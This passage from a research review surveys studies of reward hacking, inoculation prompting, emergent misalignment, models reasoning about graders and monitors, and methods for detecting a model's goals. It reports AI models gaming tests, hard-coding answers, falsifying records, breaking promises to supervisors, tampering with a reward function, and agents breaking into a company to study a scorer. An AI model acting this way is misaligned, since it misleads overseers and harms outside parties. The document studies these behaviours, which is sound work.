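An experimenter could test all three explanations at once by training the Sokoban network on puzzles whose targets are always in one corner, then moving the targets. If the network encoded the new positions but still planned routes to the corner, and altering those plans changed its moves, it would have the wrong goal. If it pushed boxes towards the corner regardless of its plans, the pushing would be a habit. If it did not encode the new positions, it would have failed to detect the change.

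## What language models pursue after training

Each agent in Langosco and colleagues' games had one reward function that the researchers could write down. Nobody can write down a single objective for the whole training of a language model, because each stage has its own. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. They then train it on demonstrations of good answers, on judgements about which answers people prefer, and on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

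A grader is the program or model that assigns the scores. Specification gaming, such as writing the answers to a grader's tests straight into the code, doesn't by itself show what a model is pursuing. The model may have a habit of fitting code to tests, value the score itself, or be trying to pass because that serves some other goal.

### The same answers under different instructions

Two groups showed in 2025 that what a model learns from training examples depends heavily on the instructions that accompany them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both habits over to ordinary conversation. The researchers then repeated the training with the line "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. Once they removed the line, the model answered in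 English but still often used capitals. A line about always using capitals had the opposite effect, although the training answers were the same each time.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on specification gaming. They trained a small model on solutions that passed the one test shown in each problem by hard-coding its answer. In some runs they added one of four instructions to write code that would work only on that test. They then removed the instruction and checked the model's solutions on the shown test and two hidden ones. The models trained with an instruction solved more problems and hard-coded fewer answers than a model trained on the same solutions without one. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the original model, perhaps because a model still learns to follow requests and write valid code from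 hard-coded solutions.

Wichers and colleagues also tried four instructions that had nothing to do with hard-coding, and these worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different wording in training and testing. Keeping the original training instructions and asking for general solutions only at test time was also less effective than any of the four inoculating instructions.

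This model learned only to imitate written solutions, so it never received a reward for passing tests. A model can therefore learn to game tests without valuing a score or ever having received one.

The technique also works on a proxy much like the red doors. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all other reviews had a lower one. They tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern, where a model that relied on ambience would do badly. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience made it rely on ambience less afterwards. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy lost by training on the misleading data.

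Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. The two-lever update shows how this could work. Training a model to imitate an answer resembles giving that answer a reward of 1, so the answer's score rises by:

learning rate × (1 − probability of the answer)

Suppose the model would normally answer in Spanish with probability 0.01. One Spanish example then raises the score for Spanish by 0.99 times the learning rate. If an instruction to answer in Spanish has already raised the probability to 0.95, the increase is only 0.05 times the learning rate, about a twentieth as much. The model still gives capitals a low probability, so it still learns to use them.

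A further experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues taught a model to write in capitals when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. An instruction that relied on this association could inoculate the model only after the model had learned it. Wichers and colleagues also found that the more strongly an instruction produced a behaviour before training, the better it usually inoculated against that behaviour, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases.

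The fifth case is harder to explain. The small model that learned from hard-coded solutions had not previously been trained to follow instructions, and none of the inoculating instructions made it hard-code anything beforehand, yet the instructions still worked. The method can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

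### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues reproduced this effect by training on examples of insecure code and of reward hacking. When they added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, the bad behaviour spread much less, although the model still wrote insecure code.

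For insecure code, a line saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical line saying only that users often asked for code did not. Tan and colleagues propose that a model treats the examples as evidence of malice and shifts its whole character to match. They suggest that an instruction accounting for the malice makes that shift unnecessary. If so, the model's later dispositions depend on both what the examples contain and what they imply about the assistant who wrote them.

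*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), studies the same problem in reinforcement learning, where the cheating does earn reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite it as evidence that training on open reward hacking leads to more misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations, and that inoculation partly prevents this. Inoculation tells the model that hacking is allowed but does not change the reward function. So the same reward for the same action can produce different dispositions, depending on whether the model was cheating or following instructions when it earned the reward.

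Inoculation may hide some of the bad behaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could still misbehave when the prompt resembled the inoculating instruction, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. The misbehaviour was less common, but did not disappear, when the model had written its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning.

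Mixing good examples with bad ones had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful conversation. The model gave almost no malicious answers to ordinary questions, but when they asked it to format its answers as code, 22.3 per cent were malicious. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation could also pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of programming.

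This fits better with Pope and Turner's idea of tendencies that activate in particular contexts than with the idea of a single goal that the model pursues everywhere. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculating instruction as a learned trigger. As a remedy, it proposes a further round of training that includes the instruction and teaches the model to answer as it would have without it.

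### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

In all these experiments the training examples contained bad behaviour. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz removed the bad behaviour from the examples, and training still made the model cheat more. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and programming problems that each came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by including a special case for the wrong one.

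The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It wrote special cases 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten attempts at each problem, selected honest solutions, and checked these with another language model and by hand. This left 146 examples, each containing the model's reasoning and code. They then trained the model on these examples without the instruction about passing the tests.

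After training, the model wrote special cases on new problems of the same kind more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, it wrote them less often. This is probably because the instruction had affected the model's reasoning even when its final answer was honest. In half of the examples, the model mentioned the tests. In 32 per cent it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20 per cent it noted that a test was wrong. In one, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered working around this, then wrote a correct function.

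This is the reverse of inoculation. Thinking about how to pass an incorrect test is unsurprising when someone has asked for it. Removing the request makes that thinking surprising, so training on it teaches the model to do it unprompted.

The effect depends on how much the model cheated before training. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. Still, in every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Training on the honest code without the reasoning would test whether the reasoning caused the increase.

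Turner, who mentored the project and suggested the idea behind it, thinks the result supports his view that training strengthens the thinking that led to an answer. One reader objected that the reasoning here was part of the text the model learned to produce, so the model unsurprisingly produced more of it. Training might not strengthen hidden computations in the same way, because it favours whatever change most easily makes the text more likely. The objection seems right, and it limits what the experiment shows about goals. The model became more likely to game tests, but the result doesn't show that it valued passing them.

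### Models that reason about their graders

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), the Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, was an early test of whether a language model would pursue the reward signal itself. The researchers gradually led a version of Claude towards more serious cheating, until it had an opportunity to rewrite its own reward function, which it did in well under 1 per cent of trials. This is evidence against a strong, general drive to tamper, but a model can pursue a high score without ever trying to change how the grader calculates it.

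More recent models often write about their graders in their chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models now produce before answering. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined how this reasoning changed during part of the reinforcement learning used to train OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The model increasingly discussed how a task might be scored or monitored, even when the task mentioned neither. It also searched more often for a grader among the files it could access.

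Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since in at least one test the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant while the share of samples that mentioned oversight rose. In another test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its release, and it discussed being evaluated much more often as training progressed. When they said that scoring below the threshold would prevent its release, there was no such increase. The reasoning therefore depends on what is at stake, and is not just a phrase that the model repeats more and more.

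Still, it is hard to tell from the reasoning why the model acts as it does. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and referred to unexplained "watchers". *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning with so many layers of guesses about what the testers want the model to think that it "permits nearly any interpretation". Turner's warning that a model can write about reward without valuing it applies here too.

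A model's stated loyalty to users can be misleading. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that had to choose between what users preferred and what a grader preferred. It chose what users preferred because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Someone who saw only the choice would have wrongly concluded that the model put users first.

A model can also act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of two versions of o3 from different points in its training, 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts contained explicit reasoning about graders, but 39 to 42 per cent ended in an action aimed at the grader. So at least 7 per cent contained the action without the reasoning. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 per cent of samples before safety training to 2.7 per cent in the released model,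 and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model's motives had improved or it had stopped writing them down.

Looking inside the network can help show what a model pursues. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 encoded information about graders, and that altering this information changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the model uses a representation of the grader, but a network can represent something without pursuing it, as the maze network did when it encoded the cheese's location while heading for the corner. To show that the grader's approval is a represented goal, researchers would need evidence that the model chooses actions because they lead to approval.

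The same question arose outside a planned experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. That suggests large-scale specification gaming, but it does not show whether the agents valued the score itself or wanted it for some other purpose, since either would give them a reason to study the scorer. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each valued only its own score. METR did not examine how training had produced this behaviour.

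### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about what earns reward and observed whether its behaviour followed, instead of relying on what it wrote about its motives. They chose a matter of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They then trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and style guides. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred double marks and users preferred single ones, while the other's implied the reverse. None of the documents described an AI system following either preference, so the copies had no example to imitate.

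The measure is:

gap = rate of double marks when the grader prefers them − rate of double marks when users prefer them

If the first copy uses double marks in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignores both would have a gap near 0. (For most of their comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, which keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is already close to 0 or 100 per cent.)

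The documents have to present the two parties' preferences as conflicting. In an earlier version of the experiment, each model learned about only one party's preference, and the results were misleading. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every new belief. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four sets the researchers examined most closely,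 and results were mixed on the other two.

They then ran the same experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
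|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted and the leadership did not want. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. These versions had not had safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The experiment resembles those that make a food repulsive and test whether a rat still presses the lever for it. A fixed habit of finishing the task at any cost would have produced about the same number of broken promises in both conditions. The late version instead used information about what the grader rewards, so its behavior is better evidence of a represented goal than anything the model wrote about rewards. However, the documents about the grader might have been more persuasive for some unnoticed reason. The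 researchers matched the two sets for length, variety and tone, but acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The result also doesn't show that the model values the grader's approval for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether approval is its final aim or only a means, for example to avoid modification. It doesn't meet the conditions Turner set for proving him wrong either, because the model did not interfere with the reward signal, and breaking the promise both completed the task and pleased the grader.

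The same method helps to distinguish specification gaming from a broader goal of satisfying the grader. A model might learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without aiming to satisfy graders in general. Højmark and colleagues took two models that another group had trained to reward-hack and compared each with its original version on a coding-style question unrelated to cheating. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Learning to hack seems to have made gpt-oss-120b much more intent on satisfying the grader, whereas Kimi K2.5 may have learned mostly tricks.

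### Recovering a goal that the experimenters chose

Nobody knows what o3 was pursuing, so these measurements can't be checked against an independent answer. One solution is to deliberately train a goal into a model and see whether an investigation can recover it. Marks and colleagues built such a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They, too, trained it to believe certain claims about what graders prefer, and it then behaved accordingly.

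Højmark and colleagues made three such models from gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they told the original model whom to please, kept the examples in which it did so, and deleted the instruction. They also had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that party were its own aim, then trained it on the results. As in Azarbal and Gillioz's experiment, training on examples with the instruction removed made the model tend to do unprompted what it had previously done on request.

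They then tested whether changing each model's beliefs would reveal whom it had learned to please. This worked for all three models on short programming tasks. For example, when the grader and users were in conflict, the model trained to please graders favoured the grader by 81 percentage points. On three longer sets of tasks, the method still identified the models trained to please graders and leadership, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average.

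Højmark and colleagues attribute this failure to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate checks showed that the training to please users had been the least successful of the three. Retraining had still shifted the model towards users. This explanation is plausible, but it means the method is better at showing how training has changed a model than which party the model favours overall.

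These tests were also easier than an audit of an unfamiliar model. The experimenters already knew which goal the model had been given, and they had only a few candidate goals to compare. They also needed to be able to retrain the model, which outsiders often can't do because they can only send it questions. Goals that arise in ordinary training may be less tidy than goals researchers plant on purpose.

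Even so, examining the four versions of o3, which came from a single course of reinforcement learning, showed that the later ones were much more sensitive to what they believed the grader wanted. A description of the rewards would not have shown when this changed or by how much. However, the method can compare only the goals that an investigator has thought of. If a model pursued a goal that none of the invented documents mentioned, its choice of quotation marks would not reveal it.
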